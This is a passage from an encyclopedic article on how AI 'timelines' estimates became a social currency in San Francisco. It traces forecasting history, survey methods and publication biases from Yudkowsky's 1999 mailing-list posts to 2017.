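# AI "timelines" culture in San Francisco: how estimates of when advanced AI arrives became a social currency

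## What "timelines" means, and what it would take for a forecast to carry status

In the San Francisco Bay Area, people who build artificial intelligence and people who worry about it use the word "timelines" for their estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. Someone with short timelines expects it soon. "What are your timelines?" is a common question there, and a writer for the New Yorker has reported it as an opening line at parties. People usually answer with a calendar year. They have practical reasons to ask, since a person who expects machines to do most office work by 2030 may choose a different career from one who expects that in 2060. But some members of these circles, and some of their critics, suspect that the answer also works as a social currency, earning the speaker attention, trust or standing whether or not it is accurate.

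The term "timelines" is loose. LessWrong, the website at the centre of the Bay Area's rationalist community, defines AI timelines as discussion of how long it will take to reach "various major milestones in AI progress", with examples ranging from human-level AI to the simulation of a mouse. It distinguishes timelines from "takeoff speed", which concerns how fast things move after human-level AI exists. People mostly pick up the phrases "short timelines", "long timelines" and "my timelines" by hearing them. The usage section of a wiki entry titled *AI timelines* contains only a reminder to explain these phrases at some point.

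The meanings of "short" and "long" also change over time. Twenty years once counted as short, but by late 2026 "short" meant a year or two. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a talk by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley. "Long timelines aren't what they used to be," Toner said, and she put a minimal form of superintelligence perhaps five to ten years away. Many people there expected it sooner.

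### Which event the year refers to

The most common target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work a human can. There is no agreed test for it, so informed people could disagree about whether it had already arrived. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball said that a model already on sale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, basically met that definition. Many disagreed, including Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

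"Transformative AI" means AI that changes the world on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term is defined by a system's effects rather than its capabilities, so an AGI that sat in a laboratory for five years would not qualify until it had effects on that scale.

A third target has become prominent because it might bring the others forward. If AI systems short of AGI can do much of the work of AI research, they may speed up the arrival of AGI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists this among the things that could accelerate progress. Cotra defines full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and its rate of progress would fall by less than 25%. Cotra admits that the 25% is arbitrary and, in Planned Obsolescence, replaces the single threshold with three. At "adequacy", AI systems left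 alone can make some progress, however slow. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the humans. At "supremacy", progress would be faster without the humans, just as chess engines already play better without human help. In 2026 Cotra guessed that adequacy would come within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. One person with one set of beliefs can therefore give at least three answers to "When will AI take over AI research?", spread over about three years. Cotra warns that when timelines are only a few years long, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median estimate.

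Forecasters at the AI Futures Project in Berkeley handle this difficulty by naming their milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give separate forecasts for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the best human researchers and no AI, and for "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats the best human experts at virtually every task. In November 2026 they all thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, but their odds of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds several darker events that people also have in mind, including the point after which human decisions no longer matter and the moment when everyone is dead.

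A person can predict automated AI research in 2028, AGI in 2030 and a transformed economy in 2037 without contradiction, because automated research may quickly produce better software while factories, robots and laws take longer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the same point in a 2023 interview quoted in a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*. When the interviewer asked for a date for "something kind of human level", Amodei began, "It depends on the thresholds."

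Differing definitions do not explain all of the spread in forecasts, though. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023. One group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Another group, asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about seventy years, which is a reason to be careful about treating a stated year as a measurement.

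### How a spread of years becomes one year

At the end of 2026, Ruth, an invented researcher, gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the middle of 2029, a 50% chance by the middle of 2035 and a 90% chance by the end of 2055. The 50% date is her median estimate. At a party she says "2035". Her colleague Karl also says "2035", but his 10%, 50% and 90% dates are 2033, 2035 and 2038.

Ruth's and Karl's forecasts differ more than they appear to. Ruth gives a 10% chance that AGI is less than three years away, and a 10% chance that it is almost thirty years away or more. Karl would be astonished by either. Suppose both are considering a safety project that needs five years to produce anything. Karl's forecast leaves ample time. If we fit a lognormal (a smooth, lopsided curve) to Ruth's dates, she has almost a 30% chance of finishing too late.

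The same curve shows that instead of "2035", Ruth could honestly have answered about 2030, her single most likely year, or about 2040, the average of all her possible dates. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out that the average breaks down if a person gives any chance to AGI never arriving, and guesses that most people mean the median. A reader replied that they usually think of the most likely year, which tends to be earlier. The confusion has also affected press coverage. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, because it was their most likely year, though their medians were later. When the group published new figures, several newspapers compared 2027 with medians, a comparison the group rejected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

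People also leave out the conditions attached to a forecast. "2030" could mean 2030 in the world as it is, or 2030 if no government intervenes. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that its forecasters had not been clear about this, and that some had assumed the opposite of what their published notes implied. The group settled on forecasting what happens if development goes as fast as technically feasible.

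The form of the question can affect the forecast. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. For machines that outperform people at every task, the 50% point was 17 years away when respondents gave years and 34 when they gave probabilities. "What are your timelines?" calls for a year, so it resembles the method that produced the nearer dates. Nobody has shown that the effect carries over to conversation, but it could make people sound as if they expect advanced AI sooner than they do.

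Some forecasters give answers that convey more than a single year but are harder to repeat to others. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at Redwood Research put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%, and added that these guesses were unstable on reflection. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Wiblin said that full automation of AI research would be shocking in 2026, "imaginable" in 2027 and plausible in 2028.

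People often give their date along with a p(doom), their stated probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and this number has the same problems. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) compares two such estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% within a decade. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gave "maybe 20%" within a year, but for a much wider class of events that includes bioweapon releases and major wars. The percentages mean little without the time frame and the events each one covers.

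### Who is asking

Most discussion of timelines comes from four groups. The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong. It is centred on Berkeley, tries to improve human reasoning and has discussed AI risk for decades. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good, and it has funded much of the research on AI safety. The third group is employees of the AI laboratories, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some of whom see systems months before the public does. The fourth is founders and investors, who stand to gain or lose money depending on when advanced AI arrives.

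The groups that discuss timelines overlap. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, posted forecasts on rationalist forums before joining OpenAI in 2022, and left to run a forecasting nonprofit. Pariser found laboratory executives, safety activists, funders, politicians and journalists among the few hundred people at The Curve. The median age of the laboratory staff and researchers there was around 30. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic on AI risk that drew people from startups, large technology companies, research nonprofits and activist groups. At gatherings like these, a remark about when advanced AI will arrive can reach a colleague, a funder and a possible employer in one afternoon.

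*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues, who described close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, with a risk that everyone comes to think alike. *Whose Safety?* (2026) discusses a harsher argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the movement to a bundle of overlapping ideologies, including rationalism and effective altruism, and connect that bundle to eugenics. Whether or not they are right about the movement's origins and values, their argument doesn't show whether people adjust their forecasts to please friends. The overlap in networks and funding is more relevant, because it gives people a reason to care what others in the community think of their forecasts.

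People outside the community react to the dates differently. At a book talk where the technology critic Paris Marx was speaking, Wennerberg asked why activists who fear extinction and activists who oppose data centres have so little to do with one another, and the audience laughed. Marx has called apocalyptic scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that makes the companies' products look more impressive. The audience at a talk like that may think a person gullible for giving an early date that would make them seem serious in Berkeley.

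### How a date could carry status

A signal is a statement or act from which others infer something about a person. If a laboratory employee says "2028", listeners may infer that she has seen something they have not. If a student says it, they may infer that he takes the subject seriously, or that he wants them to think so. A late date can also be a signal, for example of independence from the crowd. Even a sincere estimate is a signal, because listeners still learn something from it about the forecaster's social circle.

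For a forecast to earn standing in this way, listeners must believe that it reveals something and have trouble checking it. AGI forecasts plainly meet the second condition. A weather forecaster can build or lose a reputation in a month, but it may take nine years to show that a forecast of AGI by 2035 was wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's chief weaknesses. Without a track record, people judge a forecast by the speaker's confidence, employer and friends.

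They also defer, which means adopting another person's estimate in place of one worked out independently. This is often sensible. An independent impression, by contrast, is the estimate a person would give from their own reasoning, before adjusting for what others think. Kokotajlo was unusually open about deferring in August 2026. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the boost AI gives to programmers was doubling about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months instead, "partly deferring" to two colleagues who thought the pace was slower, and this pushed the forecast date later. Because the group said so in print, readers can avoid counting the colleagues' opinion twice.

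People rarely mention in conversation where their estimate came from. If ten guests at a dinner say "2030" and all ten took the year from the same blog post, the group seems to have ten independent estimates but has only one. This is an information cascade, in which people repeat earlier speakers' conclusions, so later agreement adds no evidence. Each guest may still be behaving reasonably, since ten people who agree are usually worth listening to.

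### Three claims to keep apart

The idea that timelines have become a social currency runs together three claims:

1. People use the question to open conversations.
2. People use the answer to sort one another.
3. This use changes the answers.

Several witnesses can establish the claim about conversation if they report hearing the question in ordinary social settings and can say roughly when it became common. Preferably, they would be strangers to one another, and some would come from outside the community. Jokes and complaints about the question would also help, because people seldom complain about a question they rarely hear.

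To show that timelines sort people, we would need more evidence, either that a person's answer affects who hires, funds, invites or listens to them, or that people hide their answers because they expect such effects. People do use well-known forecasters as reference points, but that is weaker evidence. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* placed their own views between "Daniel's" and "Eli's", then looked at their numbers again and withdrew much of the comparison. Not all sorting is about status, since a funder who wants results by 2028 has a practical reason to prefer applicants who think 2028 matters.

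The claim that status changes people's estimates is the hardest to prove, and it matters most. Good evidence would be a person who gives one date in public and another in private, or whose estimate changes when they move to another company and nothing else has changed. Agreement alone is not enough, because people who expect AGI soon have a reason to move to the Bay Area, so short timelines would be common there even if nobody influenced anybody. People there also read the same news. Lifland and colleagues named one METR report as the largest single cause of their revision in November 2026, and many others revised their estimates after the same report. There is also evidence against simple conformity. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. An estimate influenced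 by status may still turn out to be right, so accuracy alone cannot show whether status influenced it.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster and colleague of Kokotajlo, has come close to describing this effect in himself. He recalls that in 2021 he discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted people with short timelines or biased them towards such views. His median then was 2060. It was 2038 by January 2024 and moved to 2035 in the middle of that year. Lifland no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks it was at least partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". His recollection doesn't establish whether those people gave him good arguments or he absorbed their mood.

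## 1999 to 2016: from a planned date to a personal estimate

Researchers were predicting when human-level AI would arrive long before people discussed timelines at parties. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, expected machines to be able to do all human work within twenty years, and the statistician I. J. Good expected an "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list of such forecasts, starts with Alan Turing's from 1950. On the mailing lists of the late 1990s, though, people usually used "timeline" to mean a schedule for building AI.

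### A schedule ending in January 2008

On 18 October 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 20-year-old who later started LessWrong, posted a "hoped-for timeline" to the mailing list of the Extropians, technology enthusiasts who wanted to use science to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. The timeline ended in a "singularity", which he defined elsewhere as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence.

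In *The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) described a timeline in which little happened until July 2007. Then the Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist, would book a day of the planet's spare computing power. On 8 January 2008 it would start a "seed AI", a program able to improve itself. The program would be rewriting itself by 9 a.m. Eastern time and would control a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement by 10. By 11 its microscopic machines would be multiplying throughout the atmosphere, and at 2 p.m. the singularity would happen everywhere at once. Yudkowsky added that this was how "we ought to run things". The post is partly playful and gives no probabilities.

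Yudkowsky treated dates the same way in his other messages that year. In June, in a thread about a project called "Timeline to 2020", he wrote that "the futurist sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals" (Yudkowsky, 1999, *Re: EXTRO4*). A Singularitarian is someone who works to bring about the singularity. In September, when another member asked where his figure of 2020 came from, he replied that AI researchers would take until then "if I'm not running things", and that he would like to have it done by 2005 (Yudkowsky, 1999, *Re: Singularity?*).

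Yudkowsky set out the project at length in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), which he continued to revise in 2000. He called the plan an "interventionist timeline", meaning that it described how to change the future and did not try to project it. Elsewhere in the plan, "timeline" is a heading for short-term, mid-term and long-term tasks. He set a deadline of 2010, preferably 2005, and said this was "not the most likely date". He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and he wanted a smarter-than-human AI running before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology.

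Some of those tasks concerned other people's opinions. Yudkowsky wanted to encourage "a community spirit in Silicon Valley" that favoured the singularity, hoped that the region's millionaires would pay for the work, and discussed which ideas to spread among programmers, executives and the wider public. He was therefore also recruiting and raising money when he set these early dates. That doesn't show that he chose them to attract anyone, and he was open that they were targets.

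The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor between 2004 and 2009. LessWrong began in the same period. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), after its 2012 conference.

### The schedule turns into a forecast

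Readers treated Yudkowsky's dates as predictions anyway and noticed when they changed. In January 2001 a correspondent, Jim Fehlinger, recalled that the date had gone from 2035 to 2025 to 2008. He would be 83 in 2035, but 2008 would come before he had retired or paid off his mortgage. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) advised him to keep up the payments because the range still went to 2020, but said that even 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date.

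Yudkowsky gave several reasons for the change. He believed he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power it needed by a factor of between a thousand and ten thousand, because he had decided that the brain uses so many cells at once mainly because each one is slow. Nanotechnology had advanced faster than he expected. Finally, he had changed the question he was asking, from how ludicrous it was to think he would ever collect Social Security to when he needed to do something if he wanted it done before the singularity. A careful planner would answer the new question with a year earlier than their best guess, so the change of question may explain part of the move from 2035 to 2008.

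By October 2001 Yudkowsky was giving probabilities. When another member of the list asked what to call the various schools of thought about when the singularity would come, Dan Clemmensen replied that its members were a "fairly quantitative bunch" who "stratify primarily by projected date of the event". He put himself at 2006, Yudkowsky at 2008 and most "mainstream" projections between 2020 and 2050. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Posthuman Politics*, corrected him with a probability curve that peaked between 2008 and 2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020. He assumed no nuclear war or similar disruption and a world that contained the Singularity Institute.

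Clemmensen's remark is an early sign of people sorting one another by date. He seems to have meant only that the date was a handy label for a school of thought, and nobody in the exchange suggested that members with later dates deserved less attention.

In January 2002 somebody else asked Yudkowsky for his current estimate. They had thought he predicted 2006, but then found a range of 2008 to 2025 in the archives. Yudkowsky did not remember the earlier prediction. In *Re: When Singularity?* (2002) he gave 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. He later explained that the narrower range was his real guess, and that he had widened it until the singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside it.

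The years in this forecast had also appeared in the plan. In 1999 Yudkowsky had wanted 2005, which was now the earliest date he thought plausible. The plan's schedule had ended in January 2008, and 2008 was now the start of the likely period. He had once guessed that other people would take until 2020 without him, and 2020 was now the latest year in his range. He may have believed in roughly these years all along and built the plan around them, or the forecast's numbers may have come from the plan. It is unclear from his messages which is true, and he has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person.

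Other people on these lists were deriving dates from economics. In a January 2003 thread called "Dating TEOTWAWKI" (the end of the world as we know it), Dani Eder reasoned that a computer doing a design engineer's work around the clock would be worth about $3 million. Estimates of the brain's computing power ran from 100 to 100,000 teraflops, a teraflop being a trillion calculations per second, so the machine would pay for itself once a teraflop cost somewhere between $30,000 and $30. Eder thought those prices were 5 to 20 years away, added seven years for people to put the computers to use, and arrived at 2015 to 2030. In *RE: Dating TEOTWAWKI*, mike99 (2003), who signed the message Michael LaTorra, found the inputs too uncertain to pin down a range. Forecasters went on comparing computers with brains for years, and Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, called this a trick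 that never works. Eder and LaTorra wrote about "dating" the singularity and about its "date range", but neither used the word "timeline".

### The first "timelines"

No one is on record as having coined "timelines" in its present sense. The surviving examples suggest that it came into use gradually and was ordinary vocabulary on LessWrong by 2012. The site's index page, *AI timelines*, dates Stuart Armstrong's post "AI timeline predictions: are we getting better?" to 17 August of that year. In the title, "timeline" is still an adjective, but a commenter on the post used the plural noun, remarking that people are more likely to discuss AI timelines in public if they think those timelines are short. The commenter did not explain the plural, so readers presumably already knew it. Earlier examples may well exist in other archives, and people probably said the word before they wrote it.

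In about 2013 Carl Shulman, a researcher close to the institute, put what he called "my median timeline estimate" for roughly human-level AI near the end of the century. When Yudkowsky asked for an exact year, Shulman averaged his last several predictions and got 2083. Yudkowsky was astonished and said he had never heard a "halfway-sane" person put the median so late. He listed what he would do differently if he agreed, including worrying more about engineered diseases and climate change, and asked how they could resolve the disagreement. Another reader had assumed that the institute's core researchers would have agreed on a forecast long ago.

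Because the two men knew each other well, their exchange is useful evidence about status. Shulman's late date was surprising enough to need defending, which suggests some pressure towards earlier ones. But he stated it openly, gave reasons (slow progress in speech and vision software, and the approaching limits on shrinking computer chips), and got a long and serious reply.

By May 2013, "timelines" could mean a person's own estimates of when advanced AI would arrive. Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, wrote that several people had surveyed experts about "their AI timelines".

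### Asking experts for three dates

Muehlhauser was describing a small body of research based on surveys that asked when advanced AI would arrive. The earliest was a 1973 poll by Donald Michie of British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a LessWrong note written on behalf of Kaj Sotala, reports that one expert expected adult-level intelligence in ten years, 16 chose twenty years, 20 chose fifty years and 26 chose more than fifty. Respondents picked from a short list of periods, so the poll could not show how sure any of them were.

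Later surveys asked people for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that advanced AI would have arrived. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, used this format at a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011. Alexander Kruel asked a similar question in email interviews, and Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts a similar question in 2012 and 2013. One group consisted of the hundred most-cited living AI scientists.

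| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | 30 conference participants | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel, up to May 2013 | 19 experts, by email | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Most-cited AI scientists | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

These figures are medians. The Oxford conference medians exclude five of the 35 respondents, who thought to varying degrees that human-level AI would never arrive. If anything, excluding them makes the group's dates earlier. Among the most-cited scientists, the average 50% date was 2072, 22 years later than the median, because a few people gave very distant years. The respondents in the first two surveys were also unusually interested in the subject. At another conference in 2011, devoted to AGI, nearly half of 60 participants expected AGI before 2030.

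In MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?*, published in May 2013, Muehlhauser explained why such numbers would be very valuable. He began with a 2009 conversation in which Yudkowsky said it was obvious that self-improving AI would arrive within one to ten decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that it was possible but thought "a few thousand years" more reasonable. Muehlhauser argued that if AI may take control of history in the next several decades, people should start work now on making that go well, but if it is thousands of years away, they should attend to other problems.

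The argument works for a choice between decades and millennia. It gives much less reason to care whether a colleague says 2035 or 2045, which is the sort of difference people now discuss at parties. It also doesn't show that anyone can find the answer, and Muehlhauser himself mostly gave reasons for doubt. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, for example, the participants guessed when a program would beat the human champion. One named the right year, 1997. Thirteen guessed too early, 28 guessed too late and one said never. People who extended the trend in chess programs' performance came very close, but Muehlhauser knew of no comparable trend for AI as a whole.

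He concluded that nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. He thought this narrowed his forecast considerably, but people with medians of 2030 and 2200 could both follow the rule.

### Ninety-five predictions

By then, Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Sotala, of MIRI, had begun studying how people arrived at their dates. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) begins with psychological research on expertise. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task, can break it into parts and quickly learn whether they were right. People forecasting human-level AI get almost no such feedback.

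To compare the 95 statements, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If a person gave a 50% date, he used it. If they gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so Yudkowsky's "2005 to 2020" would become 2012. If they predicted AI slightly below or above the human level and gave no other date, he used that date unchanged. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to judge whether the speaker meant a range or a deadline.

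The predicted years varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. But more than a third of the predictions placed AI between 16 and 25 years after the date they were made. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts and 13 of the other 33. The waiting times were much the same in the 15 predictions that had already failed.

Armstrong and Sotala reported a common explanation for the cluster, which is that a person who says "twenty years" gets credit for working on something that will soon matter, and nobody can prove them wrong during their current career. This version of the claim that status distorts timelines was in print by 2012. The cluster fits it, but Armstrong and Sotala called their result only weak evidence that experts prefer that range. Muehlhauser later suggested a more innocent cause. When people have no idea how long something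 will take, ten years may feel like the soonest they can reasonably say, and more than fifty may feel overconfident. The reputational explanation also fits the shortest timelines of 2026 poorly, because everyone will soon be able to check a two-year forecast.

### Do people date the singularity within their own lifetimes?

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict the technology will arrive just in time to save them. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk about colleagues who expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. Maes didn't keep the data, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalled that she had plotted each person's predicted date against the year they would turn seventy, and that the two matched in every case.

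Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired magazine, revived the idea in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on his blog The Technium. Garreau is Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed a similar hope for other technologies. Kelly defined the "point" as the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive, and proposed a law that most favourable predictions are set to come true by then. He and a helper collected all the predictions of the singularity they could find. About half placed it within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everyone lives to 100.

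This is much weaker than what Brooks remembered. A forty-year-old who expects to live to 100 satisfies Kelly's law by naming any year in the next sixty, so half is not an impressive share. Kelly's chart also used single years where people had given ranges. He listed Yudkowsky under 2005, the earliest year in a range that ran to 2020, and Nick Bostrom under 2004, though Bostrom had spread his forecast over the century and beyond.

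Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's remaining lifespan for 55 of the predictions they studied. If Maes was right, the predicted dates should cluster around the predictors' expected deaths. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. An earlier count by Sotala is closer to a test of Kelly's version. He assumed that people live to 80 and found that 31 of 65 predicted dates fell within the predictor's lifetime and 34 fell after it.

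AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, also tested the claim by looking at forecasters' ages. If people's forecasts reflected a wish for AI to arrive before they died, older people should expect it sooner. In the project's *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which uses a revised version of the same collection, the correlation between age and waiting time was practically zero (−0.017). *The Maes-Garreau Law*, also from AI Impacts, treats this as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly influence AI forecasts. It adds that Maes could still have been right about the people she studied, because copying a mind into a computer might save a person's life directly, whereas human-level AI would not. Fehlinger did compare Yudkowsky's dates with his own life expectancy, but he was a reader of the forecast, and his age did not influence it.

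### A misread column

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) identified a mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts' predictions of when AI would arrive were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. The result had suggested that researchers knew nothing useful about the question. Grace pointed out that the published spreadsheet had no column separating the two groups. It did have a column for how each person had reached their prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had that label, the same as the number of supposed experts.

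The "expert" label applied to experts who relied on intuition and to outsiders who relied on experts. Experts who gave an argument went into the other group. As a result, Brooks, Good, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and two other people appeared in both groups. Brad Darrach, a journalist, counted as an expert, while the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter did not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made an error.

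Armstrong then counted the predictions again, using four groups that AI Impacts had defined. The table shows his percentages beside AI Impacts' medians for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away | Median year, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
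| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups differ, but the cluster partly remained, since every group except the "others" still favoured 10 to 25 years. However, Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and the medians for futurists and others are each based on six people.

AI Impacts had also cleaned the collection. It removed duplicates, survey results entered as one person's prediction, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and statements that were not about general AI. These removals and a few additions reduced the collection from 95 predictions to 65. The median year by Armstrong's method was still 2030. AI Impacts preferred to record the earliest year by which a person considered AI more likely than not to have arrived, which gave a median of 2037. The expected wait was similar in predictions made before and after 2000.

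### Who publishes a date

The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers matters because outsiders usually hear from the people with the strongest interest in the subject. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, reported that about 85% of AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher, and that the two groups' medians were eighteen years apart. She offered three possible reasons. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people commonly do. They may know something that others don't. Or people who already thought AGI was near may have been more likely to work on it. Grace found it hard to believe that this last effect played no part, but the shapes of the groups' forecasts fitted all three reasons about equally well.

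AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* uses the gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers as a rough upper limit on the bias from optimists choosing to enter the field. That gap was about two decades. The same bias affects surveys, because about 80% of those AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers. Anyone averaging the available forecasts gave extra weight to people who had joined the field partly because they expected it to succeed.

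A second filter is people's choice of whether to speak. By June 2015 AI Impacts knew of about 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Its *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* lists reasons why early dates would be over-represented among them. People tend to announce beliefs that they think others lack. Somebody who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than somebody who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has more reason to print it. The people who collect predictions add to the problem. Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a machine would pass Turing's test by 2029, and only Kurzweil's side of the bet was included in the collection as a prediction.

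To estimate how much this matters, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people. A survey respondent usually agrees to take part before seeing the question, answers anonymously and gains nothing from being associated with an early date. In three comparisons, the survey median was 23, 11 and 7 years later than the median for public statements. It was 2 years earlier among the AGI researchers Kruel interviewed, and the remaining three surveys fell within the expected range. AI Impacts described the difference as roughly a decade on one page and as less than a decade on another. Each group was small, so the direction of the difference is more believable than its size.

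This is some of the best early evidence that publicly stated timelines tend to be shorter, but it compares different people. It suggests that those who expect AI soon are more willing to say so. It can't show whether anyone gave an earlier date in public than in private. Either way, listeners will hear earlier dates than the ones people believe.

### "Very little"

In October 2015, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving, was deciding how much attention to pay to the risks of advanced AI. Muehlhauser, who had moved there from MIRI, reviewed what people knew about when the technology would arrive (Muehlhauser 2015). He updated the review three times in 2016.

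He tried to make the question precise. A machine would count as "high-level machine intelligence" if, with at most six months of training, it could match the median worker in 95% of the occupations that the US government lists, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Hardly any existing forecasts were this specific, so they were difficult to combine.

Muehlhauser wrote that "very little" was known about when the machine would arrive. He gave a 70% chance that it would come between 10 and 120 years later, and described even that estimate as unstable. The surveys and the trends in computer hardware were both weak evidence for the twenty-first century, but he warned against treating them as independent evidence, because the experts surveyed had probably read the well-known hardware-based forecasts by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. The individual predictions were not very diverse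 either. About 70% came from three groups: the first generation of AI scientists, a "tight-knit" set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and the people Kruel had interviewed.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy argued that advanced AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. Despite such wide uncertainty, its leaders considered this enough to justify making the risks a priority. The estimate was bold enough at the time that they spent thousands of words defending it.

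Muehlhauser also reported that when he discussed these forecasts with other people, he sometimes seemed to change their minds about part of their reasoning, such as how much to learn from past failed predictions, but their overall estimates rarely changed. He suspected that their estimates had never come from these arguments, and that the same might be true of his own.

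## 2017 to 2019: alarm after AlphaGo and the accusation of a scam

Muehlhauser had noticed that arguments rarely changed anyone's overall estimate, but in early 2017 a number of people in and around the Bay Area began to expect AGI much sooner. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz came across some of them that February at an AGI unconference (a meeting whose participants set the programme) in San Francisco. He recalls in his essay "The First Circle" that he had just arrived from New York and was having an unimportant conversation when he noticed four people on the floor having an important one. They were discussing whether and when AGI would arrive and what anyone could do about it, but mainly when. Mowshowitz deeply respected them, and they expected it much sooner than he had. He found the discussion "sacred", so he sat on a nearby couch and listened silently for about an hour.

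When the group changed rooms, they invited Mowshowitz to join. The others explained the rules of the conversation as he broke them. People made "I" statements about their beliefs, their feelings and what they noticed in their own bodies. One participant was freaking out. Mowshowitz said he was too, and told someone who denied freaking out that they were as well.

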